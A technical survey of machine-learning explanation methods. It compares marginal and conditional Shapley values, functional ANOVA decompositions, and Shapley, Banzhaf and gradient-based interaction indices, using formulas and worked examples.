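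Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they ran one experiment to support each. In the first, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults. They reset up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, in the order of the Shapley values, and the predicted risk fell much further with marginal values than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that resetting it produces.

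The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. However, the model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. When they switched to an elastic net, the model's own weights spread the credit across such a group. Part of the advantage of conditional masking may therefore have come from using a lasso.

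*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the division between the two purposes, arguing that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It still prefers marginal values for a court case and conditional values in a hospital, and it proposes splitting the conditional value to show both kinds of influence.

The choice between marginal and conditional masking matters more for some datasets than others. Oh ranked features under both, using similar rows to approximate conditional masking. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 to 0.82 for medical insurance but 0.47 to 0.58 for California housing, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. In a synthetic test with correlated features, marginal masking identified the interacting pair more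 accurately.

The case for marginal masking is stronger for interactions than for single-feature scores, because someone who asks for an interaction usually wants to know whether the model itself combines two features.

### A decomposition for dependent features

Hooker's 2007 version instead requires each part to be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its features, a condition known as hierarchical orthogonality. A function of either feature alone then cannot predict any of a pair's part, but the two main effects may be correlated. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features, the parts x₁, x₂ and 0 satisfy this condition at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so the interaction is zero.

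The table compares this generalized functional ANOVA with the three kinds of masking, for standard normal features with correlation r:

| Method | Interaction in x₁ + x₂ | Interaction in x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | x₁x₂ |
| Marginal masking | 0 | x₁x₂ + r |
| Conditional masking | −r(x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ − r(x₁² + x₂²) + r |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 0 | x₁x₂ − r(x₁² + x₂² − 2)/(1 + r²) − r |

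Even with marginal masking, the result for the product depends on the correlation, because the average output with no features known is r. The generalized decomposition assigns no interaction to the sum, but the size of the interaction it assigns to the product still depends on the data. When x₁ and x₂ usually rise and fall together, their product resembles a sum of squares, and the method assigns that part of the product to the main effects.

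The decomposition is useful only if it is unique. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) proves uniqueness under two conditions, which exclude extreme forms of dependence, such as features that determine one another exactly. Until recently, however, there was no general formula for computing the parts.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derived an exact decomposition for features with a limited number of possible values. It works for any dependence between features, but it is unique only if every combination of values can occur. If two binary features are always equal, for example, one can attribute a model's output entirely to either of them. When several decompositions are possible, their algorithm considers main effects first, then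 pairs, then larger groups.

They used R², the share of the output's variance that an explanation accounts for, to measure how well main effects alone reproduce a model's output. R² was about 1 for a model that identifies poisonous mushrooms, 0.45 for the board game Connect-4, 0.36 for the video game Dota 2 and 0.003 for poker hands. The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends on matches and sequences among its cards. For a network that recognises handwritten digits in black and white, main effects alone gave an R² of 0.54. Adding interactions between nearby pixels raised this to 0.86, using 10,000 terms and 15 minutes of computation.

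High R² values need careful interpretation when most combinations of features are missing from the data. The mushroom dataset has 8,124 rows, but its 22 features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. Ferrere and colleagues show the problem with two binary features that are never both 1. Main effects can reproduce any function on the three combinations that remain. For example, an OR gate equals x₁ + x₂ on all three. Its interaction appears only at the missing combination, so an R² of 1 shows only that the model is additive on the data.

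Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the result to continuous features in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They assume that the features lie within fixed limits and that their joint probability density is bounded above and never close to zero. They build each part from products of Legendre polynomials, which average zero over an interval, and divide each product by the density of the features it uses. When this quotient is multiplied by a function of only some of those features and averaged over the data, the density cancels. This leaves an ordinary integral equal to zero, so the parts are hierarchically orthogonal. The authors also prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one stable expansion in these terms, so the parts can be found by estimating the coefficients with least squares.

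Their simple estimator, limited to main effects and pairs, reached an R² between 0.85 and 1.00 for four types of model on six datasets. For the neural networks, main effects alone gave 0.94 on census incomes and 0.88 on California housing. Some of the missing variance comes from the estimation rather than from larger interactions, since the estimator reached only 0.94 on California housing even for a model made up entirely of one-feature functions. Ferrere and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and have not analysed its statistical error. The density condition also excludes some of the hardest cases, such as heights and weights, where many combinations never occur.

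### Dividing the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues use GRANITE to look for regions of the data where the choice of method hardly matters. They prove that two explanations with the same masking but different levels of interaction differ only by a weighted sum of interactions. Explanations with marginal masking differ from those with conditional masking only because of dependence between features. If a region has neither interactions nor dependence, all of these methods agree within it.

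The algorithm grows a small decision tree. It tries many ways of splitting the data on one feature, computes two explanations on each side, and keeps the split that most reduces the difference between them. It then repeats this in each new region. In the earlier toy model, 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, a split on the two values of x₂ turns the interaction into a main effect of 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. The feature x₄ depends on x₃, which also has two values, and a split on x₃ removes that dependence. The model still contains the interaction, but the tree expresses it as a rule that a reader can follow.

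GRANITE split hourly bike rental data into working days and other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single average curve for the hour would blur this difference. Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained after three levels of splitting, which allow at most eight regions. Of the disagreement between explanations that include interactions and those that leave them out, 3% to 6% remained. Of the disagreement between marginal and conditional masking, 2% to 5% remained for explanations of the loss and 11% to 16% for explanations of predictions.

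The method works best when effects change abruptly. For the product of two independent features spread evenly between −1 and +1, halving the range of one feature leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance, and each further halving leaves a quarter of what remained, so no finite number of regions removes it completely. Herbinger and colleagues therefore also allow the algorithm to keep interactions between pairs of features and remove only those among three or more. On the bike data, this version separated working days from other days and kept the interaction between hour and temperature, which can be shown for each region. Temperature had its strongest effect at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

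## Which Shapley interaction index should one use?

An explanation that scores only single features and pairs must either drop the interactions among three or more features or distribute them among those scores. If it drops them, the scores no longer add up to the output. There are several ways to distribute them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, characterise each interaction index by how it distributes these larger interactions, and note that no index satisfies every axiom that researchers have proposed.

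### Why the four axioms leave a choice

A function that outputs c when all the features in a set R are present, and 0 otherwise, is a pure interaction, because its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is a(R) = c. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of pure interactions, so the scores a linear index gives to pure interactions determine the index.

For single features, the other three axioms determine those scores. The dummy axiom gives features outside R a score of zero, and symmetry and efficiency then split c equally among the r features in R, as the Shapley value does.

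Now suppose that pairs also receive scores and that R has three features. By symmetry, all three features get the same score x and all three pairs get the same score y. Efficiency requires 3x + 3y = c, and the axioms don't restrict x or y any further. An index that gives each feature its Shapley value and every pair zero would satisfy all four axioms but give no information about interactions.

The axioms do narrow the field. Let d be the number of features, s the size of the group S, and t the size of a context T that shares no features with S. The discrete derivative of a group of any size is

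Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(s − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S.

Roubens and Grabisch proved that every index satisfying linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom is a weighted sum of these derivatives, with weights that depend only on s and t. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice among such indices as an open research question. Each proposal below adds a requirement that singles out one set of weights.

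### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of these proposals for groups of any size, from Roubens and Grabisch, drops the efficiency axiom and adds a recursive one. Under the recursive axiom, the interaction between two features is the Shapley value of the pair merged into one player, minus each feature's Shapley value when the other is absent from the game. In "not bad", which has no other words, this equals the discrete derivative, +4.

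The formula for a group S is

I(S) = Σ [t!(d − s − t)!/(d − s + 1)!] Δ_S v(T), summed over all contexts T.

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a simple origin for the weights. If the features of S are joined into one block and the block is shuffled with the remaining features, the index is the average discrete derivative of S when the features before the block are present. When S is a single feature, the index is the Shapley value.

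The single-feature scores already add up to the whole change in output, and the group scores are added to that. For "not bad", the single-word scores are +1 and 0 and the pair's score is +4, which total 5, while the output changes by only 1. The excess can be larger. For a product of d features that are all 1, with a baseline of zeros, each pair receives 1/(d − 1). There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so together they receive d/2, while the output is 1.

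### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency by correcting the scores of smaller groups. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group that receives a score. Later papers write k for this maximum order and call the index k-SII. Groups of size k keep their Shapley interaction score. For smaller groups, the score at maximum order k comes from the one at k − 1:

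Φₖ(S) = Φₖ₋₁(S) + Bₖ₋ₛ Σ I(S ∪ K), summed over all sets K of k − s features outside S.

The B's are Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. At order 2, only −1/2 matters, so each feature's individual score is its Shapley value minus half of its interaction with every other feature. In "not bad", this changes the score of "not" from +1 to −1 and the score of "bad" from 0 to −2, which are their main effects.

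In an example from *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024), latitude and longitude both had positive Shapley values for the predicted price of a house in San Francisco. With the correction at order 2, the contribution of latitude almost vanished, and most of it moved to the interaction with longitude. Latitude mattered mainly because, together with longitude, it identified the city.

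When k equals the number of features, n-Shapley values are the Möbius coefficients. Raising k therefore takes an explanation from Shapley values to a complete decomposition, but high-order interactions are hard to estimate when masking averages over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on an interaction of one known order. With enough samples, they measured a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, even with a million samples for each value of v. Too few samples also produced false interactions of lower order.

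### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and add an interaction distribution axiom instead. It requires that a pure interaction contribute nothing to any smaller group, unless that group has the maximum order k. The scores below the maximum order are then Möbius coefficients, and groups of size k absorb everything larger:

- if s < k, the score is a(S);
- if s = k, the score is (k/d) Σ Δ_S v(T)/C(d − 1, t), summed over all contexts T.

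Here C(d − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from d − 1. The second formula is also an average over random orderings, but the members of S are placed individually rather than as a single block. For each ordering, one takes the discrete derivative of S when the only features present are those that come before every member of S.

The name comes from the Taylor series. Suppose that each feature is kept independently with probability p, and let g(p) be the expected output. Then g(0) is v(∅) and g(1) is the ordinary prediction. A Taylor expansion around p = 0 writes g(1) as a sum of terms computed from the derivatives of g at 0, plus a remainder. The terms before the remainder give the scores of groups smaller than k, and the remainder is divided among the groups of size k to give their scores.

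Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. Most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, meaning that when the main effects lowered the predicted price, the interaction usually raised it. The index suits this kind of finding because it first credits each feature with its full effect on the baseline, even if another feature has the same effect, and then uses the pair score to remove the duplication.

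### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value, that it solves a regression problem. Suppose we want to predict the model's output on every masked input by adding up the scores of the features that remain. Under a particular weighting of the masks, the scores with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap extends the sum to groups of up to k features. It chooses scores φ(S) to minimise

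Σ μ(T) [v(T) − Σ φ(S)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all masks T and the inner sum over all groups S inside T with at most k features. The weight of a mask that keeps t features is

μ(T) = (d − 1)/(C(d, t) t (d − t)).

It is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the fit must be exact there, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that only this weighting gives a regression-based index that satisfies all four axioms. The solution can be written with Möbius coefficients:

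φ(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k − s) [s/(k + s)] C(k, s) Σ a(R) C(r − 1, k)/C(r + k − 1, k + s),

summed over all sets R that contain S and have more than k features. Each score is the group's own Möbius coefficient plus a correction for the larger interactions that the polynomial cannot represent. The factor (−1)^(k − s) makes the sign of the correction alternate from one group size to the next.

KernelSHAP-IQ later showed that the Shapley interaction index for pairs also solves a least-squares problem, but in two stages. The first stage fits the Shapley values, which give each feature half of every pair interaction. The second corrects the fit on masks that keep only one feature of a pair, where that half should not count. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for pairs when there are at least four features, and support a version for larger groups with numerical checks. Both Faith-Shap and n-Shapley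 values can therefore be called the best fit, by different criteria.

### Banzhaf interactions

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power, averages a feature's effect over all contexts with equal weight. Its extension to groups does the same for discrete derivatives:

B(S) = (1/2^(d − s)) Σ Δ_S v(T), summed over all contexts T.

This amounts to tossing a fair coin for every feature outside the group. Instead of efficiency, the index satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores.

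Faith-Banzhaf is the corresponding polynomial fit, with every mask weighted equally. Its formula is

φ(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k − s) Σ (1/2)^(r − s) C(r − s − 1, k − s) a(R),

over the same larger sets R as before. For groups of size k, it agrees with the Banzhaf interaction index. The fit need not match the output at the full input, so the scores may not add up to the prediction.

Masking each feature with probability one half removes about half of the input, which can leave an image unrecognisable or a caption ambiguous. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) therefore keep each feature with a probability p that the user chooses. They explain models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image. Setting p above 0.5 gives more weight to lightly masked inputs, which look more like the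 model's training data. A user who wants one score per feature can add p times the sum of a feature's pair scores to its own score. In tests on two image collections, explanations that included pairs outperformed those with only single features.

Tsai and colleagues express the indices in a common form that makes them easier to compare. For a group of the maximum order, each score is an average discrete derivative when every other feature is kept with probability p. The indices differ in how much weight they give to each value of p. For pairs at maximum order 2, the weights are:

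| Index | Weight on p |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction, n-Shapley | equal for all p from 0 to 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − p), highest when almost everything is masked |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p), highest at one half |
| Banzhaf, Faith-Banzhaf | only p = 1/2 |
| Weighted Banzhaf | only the chosen p |

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves the first row for groups of any size: averaging weighted Banzhaf interactions evenly over p gives the Shapley interaction index.

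### A three-way interaction

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the indices on the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if masked. With all three present, the output is 3 + c. At maximum order 2, an index has to divide the three-way term c among smaller groups.

For Shapley-Taylor, a pair's discrete derivative is c if the third feature comes before both members of the pair, and zero otherwise. The third feature comes first in a third of orderings, so each pair receives c/3 and the main effects stay at 1. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single block, and the third feature comes before that block in half of orderings, so each pair receives c/2. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs. Subtracting half of each pair's score leaves a main effect of 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6.

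The 2020 preprint of the Shapley-Taylor paper mistakenly gives this main effect as 1 − c/3. The scores would then add up to 3 + c/2, which violates efficiency.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | c/3 | 3 + c |
| Shapley interaction | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | 3 + 5c/2 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 3 + c |
| Faith-Shap | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | 3 + c |

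Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions and can then give main effects the wrong sign. They attribute this to the index's lack of efficiency. But Faith-Shap is efficient and gives the same result as n-Shapley values. The main effects are negative in both when c exceeds 6, although each feature on its own raises the output by 1.

The negative scores improve the overall fit. If c = 12, the true outputs with one, two and three features are 1, 2 and 15. Shapley-Taylor scores of 1 and 4 predict 1, 6 and 15, which is exact for one feature but off by 4 for two. Faith-Shap scores of −1 and 6 predict −1, 4 and 15, which is off by 2 for both one and two features. Over the six masks with one or two features, the total squared error is 48 for Shapley-Taylor and 24 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap's scores together therefore predict outputs better on average,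 but its score of −1 is not the effect of adding one feature to the baseline.

The indices diverge further when larger interactions are involved. Setting the maximum order to 2 in the formulas gives these shares of a pure interaction of size 1 among r features:

| Index | Each pair | Each feature | All pairs, all features (r = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/(r(r − 1)) | 0 | 1 and 0 |
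| n-Shapley | 1/(r − 1) | 1/r − 1/2 | 5 and −4 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(r(r + 1)) | −2(r − 2)/(r(r + 1)) | 2.45 and −1.45 |

With ten features, n-Shapley values assign five times the interaction to pairs and subtract four times as much from single features. The objection about inflation therefore still applies after the correction for efficiency.

### Eleven people and a shared task

Tsai and colleagues argue the other side with a game in which 11 people can work on a task. It takes at least two people, so a team of zero or one produces nothing. A larger team of m people produces

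m − p × m(m − 1)/2,

where p is now the loss from friction between each pair. They argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. With p = 0.1 and a maximum order of 2, the indices give these scores. The last column adds them up for a team of six, whose true output is 4.5.

| Index | Each person | Each pair | Prediction for six people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
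| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 4.4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 1.3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 4.5 |

The Faith-Banzhaf prediction includes a constant of −0.24. The n-Shapley values equal the Shapley interaction scores here because the pair scores to be subtracted are zero.

The different signs come from the rule that one person alone produces nothing. When nobody else is present, a pair's discrete derivative is +1.9, because two people can do what neither can do alone. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with two or more it is −0.1. The Shapley interaction index weights the ten possible team sizes equally, which gives a score of zero. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the empty team, enough to make the score positive. Faith-Shap puts only 4.5% there and the Banzhaf index 0.2%,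 and both scores are negative.

If friction rises to p = 0.2, all 11 people together produce nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though a team of five or six would produce 3. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, so its scores reflect both the useful work and the friction.

This example favours Faith-Shap because its question is about typical teams. For one person working alone, Faith-Shap predicts an output of 0.95 when the true output is 0. Only the Shapley-Taylor scores in the table give the exact answer.

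A second game has the same pattern with the signs reversed. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine, and building several at once reduces the cost of each additional one, so members should benefit from cooperating. But a single member can use a turbine the family already owns, at no building cost, which makes the discrete derivative strongly negative for the empty team. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29, the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, and Faith-Shap gives +0.07.

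### The majority function

The majority function outputs 1 when at least half of its features are present, which means two or more when there are three features. In that case, a pair's discrete derivative is +1 when the third feature is absent, because both members are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either member is enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero for every pair. Its score for the interaction among all three features is −2.

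The Shapley interaction index gives every pair of features a score of zero for majority functions with three or more features. Dhamdhere and colleagues see this as a serious flaw, since a majority depends on features acting together. As features are added, the sum of the index's scores over all groups grows without limit and alternates in sign, although the function's output never exceeds 1. The Shapley-Taylor index at order 2 gives single features zero and divides the output equally among the pairs, so each pair receives 1/3 when there are three features.

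Faith-Shap has the same property they criticise. For three features, its formula gives each pair zero and each feature 1/3. Faith-Shap and Banzhaf pair scores are zero whenever the number of features is odd. Both indices give equal weight to light and heavy masking, so the positive and negative derivatives cancel. Shapley-Taylor avoids the zero by giving more weight to heavy masking, where the pair is still needed.

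A score of zero is a correct average here, but it describes the function poorly. The pair score of 1/3 doesn't show that the two features become substitutes once a third is present. Scoring the triple as well removes the disagreement, because at order 3, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all equal the Möbius coefficients, which are 0 for each feature, +1 for each pair and −2 for the triple.

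### What happens when the maximum order changes

KernelSHAP-IQ raises the practical objection that Faith-Shap's scores depend on the chosen maximum order. A pair's score may differ between maximum orders 2 and 3, and there is no known simple formula that expresses the lower-order scores as averages of discrete derivatives. Scores from the Shapley interaction index do not depend on the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues consider this independence a weakness, because an index must take into account which groups will receive a share in order to divide up the output.

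A pure four-way interaction of size 1 shows how much the choice can matter. The table gives the score of a pair inside it:

| Index | Maximum order 2 | Maximum order 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| n-Shapley | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |

The objection also applies to n-Shapley values, since their pair score changes sign too. Only the Shapley interaction scores they are built from stay fixed. A group's Shapley-Taylor score also changes, but only once, when the maximum order rises above the group's size and the score becomes the group's Möbius coefficient.

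### Choosing by purpose

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a software package that computes all of these indices. They warn that users can misinterpret the scores if they choose the wrong index for their application, and they recommend n-Shapley values as a good default. The argument for this default is that it stays close to existing practice. Its scores start from ordinary Shapley values, add up to the output and, when pairs are the top order, use a pair score that does not depend on k. The argument is less convincing when a model has many large interactions, because of the inflated pair scores and negative main effects described above.

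Faith-Shap is the better choice for predicting how the model responds to masking. Muschalik and colleagues measured how well each index reproduced the model's outputs in several applications, using R² with Shapley weights. Adding pairs to single-feature scores greatly improved the fit. Faith-Shap improved with every further increase in the maximum order, while Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values did not always improve. Faith-Shap's advantage is expected because it optimises this measure, but the measure is also the relevant one for this purpose. If the scores need not add up to the prediction, Faith-Banzhaf serves the same purpose and weights every mask equally.

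Shapley-Taylor suits questions about what features do when added to a meaningful baseline. For example, a doctor might want to know the effect of each drug alone, and then what combinations add. Each single-drug score measures that drug's effect alone, even when larger combinations are included. Shapley-Taylor's top-order scores are harder to interpret because they also contain shares of every larger interaction. If the baseline is arbitrary, such as a blank image, the index's emphasis on heavily masked inputs is a disadvantage.

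One can use the Shapley interaction index directly to find out whether two features tend to reinforce or replace each other across many contexts, treating each score as an average rather than a share of the output. When heavily masked inputs make little sense, weighted Banzhaf interactions with a high p keep the comparison closer to the original input. The value of p should be reported with the results because the scores depend on it. In the three-way example, each pair receives cp, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 changes its score from 0.5c to 0.9c.

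The amount of computation required may also influence the choice, although methods such as *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) can obtain several indices from one set of fitted trees. Calculating more than one can show that the maximum order is too low. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are identical when a model has no interactions above the maximum order, assuming marginal masking, or conditional masking with independent features. If exact scores from two of these indices differ, the value function must contain interactions above that order, and the next step is to raise it. This may not be enough for every model, since a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order.

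## How can gradients measure pairwise interactions?

The interaction indices described so far need only a model's outputs on masked inputs. Neural networks also have gradients, which give the change in output for a small change in each feature. One backward pass computes them for all the features. A mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, measures how the gradient for one feature changes as another feature changes. Tsang and colleagues point out that it is the small-step version of the discrete derivative, because dividing the four-term difference by both step sizes approximates it.

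For a smooth function of two features, the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between baseline and input equals the discrete derivative. The methods below use the mixed derivative only along a single line through that rectangle or at a single point in it.

### Integrated Gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring single features, in 2017. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and averages each feature's gradient along the way:

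φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) because, at every point on the path, the features' contributions add up to the slope of the output along the path. This property is efficiency, also known as completeness in the literature on gradients. The formula comes from the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players who can participate partially.

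The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can differ widely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, which they consider fairer. However, setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so the equal split is easier to defend if the question is about masking.

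### Applying the method to its own scores

The score φᵢ(x) is a function of the input, so it also has gradients if the network is smooth. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time to measure how much feature j contributes to feature i's score. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives.

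The first step is to differentiate φᵢ with respect to another feature xⱼ. A small change in xⱼ moves the point at fraction α of the path by α times as much, which puts a factor of α inside the integral:

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The second step averages this derivative along the path, using a new fraction β. At fraction β, the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ has shrunk to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which supplies a factor of β. Multiplying by xⱼ − x′ⱼ gives

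Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

For a feature paired with itself, the formula has an extra term,

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

because xᵢ also appears outside the integral in φᵢ.

The entries form a table with one row and one column per feature. Each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score, so the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′). The table is symmetric (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ), and a pair's full score is the sum of its two equal entries. Janizek and colleagues treat the diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ as the main effect. If a feature has no interactions, its main effect equals its Integrated Gradients score.

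The formula depends on α and β only through their product u = αβ, so the double integral reduces to a single integral that weights the second derivative at fraction u of the path by −u ln u. This weight is zero at both the baseline and the input, and highest about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input.

When no single baseline is suitable, Janizek and colleagues average the table over many baselines drawn from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians.

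### XOR and the plain Hessian

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes the XOR of two features, so its output is large when exactly one is on and close to zero otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases. At (0, 0), every entry is zero because nothing differs from the baseline. At (1, 1), each feature has a main effect of +5.48 and each off-diagonal entry is −5.48. Each feature would raise the output, but their interaction cancels the increase.

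A simpler approach takes the second derivatives at the input, without averaging. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski used it in 2019 to find interactions in Bayesian neural networks. It fails on the XOR network because the output has levelled off at all four possible inputs, so every second derivative there is zero. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason for integrating along a path. A confident classifier's output has often levelled off too, since small changes to a clear-cut input barely affect it.

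### Networks with ReLU units

Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If the other layers are linear, the network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero within each linear region and undefined at the boundaries between regions. Features interact only through the changes in slope at these boundaries. The formula for Integrated Hessians doesn't capture those changes, so it gives zero for every pair.

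Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

The β here sets the sharpness of SoftPlus and is unrelated to the fraction β above. The paper mistakenly prints the exponent with a minus sign. The network keeps its trained weights. The slope of SoftPlus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is a bump with an area of 1 and a height of β/4. A higher β makes SoftPlus follow ReLU more closely but also makes the bump narrower, so sampling the path at a limited number of points may miss it.

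For a network with one SoftPlus unit and d features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to estimate an entry to within an error of ε grows no faster than dβ²/ε. Halving β therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. In random networks with five and ten hidden layers, a lower β also reduced the number of steps, especially in the deeper network. In practice, Janizek and colleagues usually needed about 50 sample points, and never more than about 300.

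However, smoothing changes the function. At z = 0, SoftPlus gives 0.69/β where ReLU gives 0, so the scores describe a slightly different network. Janizek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that outputs and single-feature scores change little, but it is still worth comparing the two networks' outputs. Smooth units such as GELU, which are common in language models, don't need to be replaced.

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1, with a discrete derivative of +1. At (1, 1), as β grows, the method's two off-diagonal entries each approach 0.17 and its two main effects each approach 0.33, which add up to the output of 1. The plain Hessian at that point approaches zero.

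In ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), x₂ suppresses the effect of x₁. The output is 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 0 with both, so the discrete derivative is −0.5. But x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the unit stays off. Every entry therefore approaches zero as β grows, so the interaction disappears from the explanation.

### How much of a product goes to its pair?

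With a baseline of zeros, the function x₁x₂ is a pure interaction. Its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and the average of αβ over the two integrals is 1/4, so each off-diagonal entry is x₁x₂/4. The extra term makes each diagonal entry x₁x₂/4 as well:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | x₁x₂/4 | x₁x₂/4 |
| x₂ | x₁x₂/4 | x₁x₂/4 |

The table therefore labels half of a pure interaction as main effects.

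Tsang and colleagues object to this. Their Set Attribution axiom requires that in x₁x₂ + x₃, the pair receive exactly x₁x₂ and the third feature exactly x₃. But for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the axiom would give the pair the entire output, including the main effects. It therefore requires the pair's total contribution, not just its interaction effect. Janizek and colleagues reply that they set out to measure a different quantity.

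Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Their baseline test applies to methods that score groups of up to k features. To pass, a method must attribute a pure interaction among k or fewer features entirely to the group of those features. Integrated Hessians fails this test for x₁x₂.

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁²x₂. Any analytic function (roughly, one that equals its Taylor series) is a sum of monomials centred on the baseline. If a method is linear, and its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function itself, then its scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic function. In a monomial where feature i has power mᵢ and the powers add up to M, Integrated Hessians gives feature i a share of mᵢ²/M² and the pair i, j a share of 2mᵢmⱼ/M².

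These shares can distort comparisons between pairs. At the input (1, 1), x₁x₂ and x₁⁹x₂ are both pure interactions of size 1, but the pair's share is 50% in the first and 18% in the second. Integrated Hessians would therefore rank the interaction in x₁x₂ far above the one in x₁⁹x₂, although masking affects the two functions identically.

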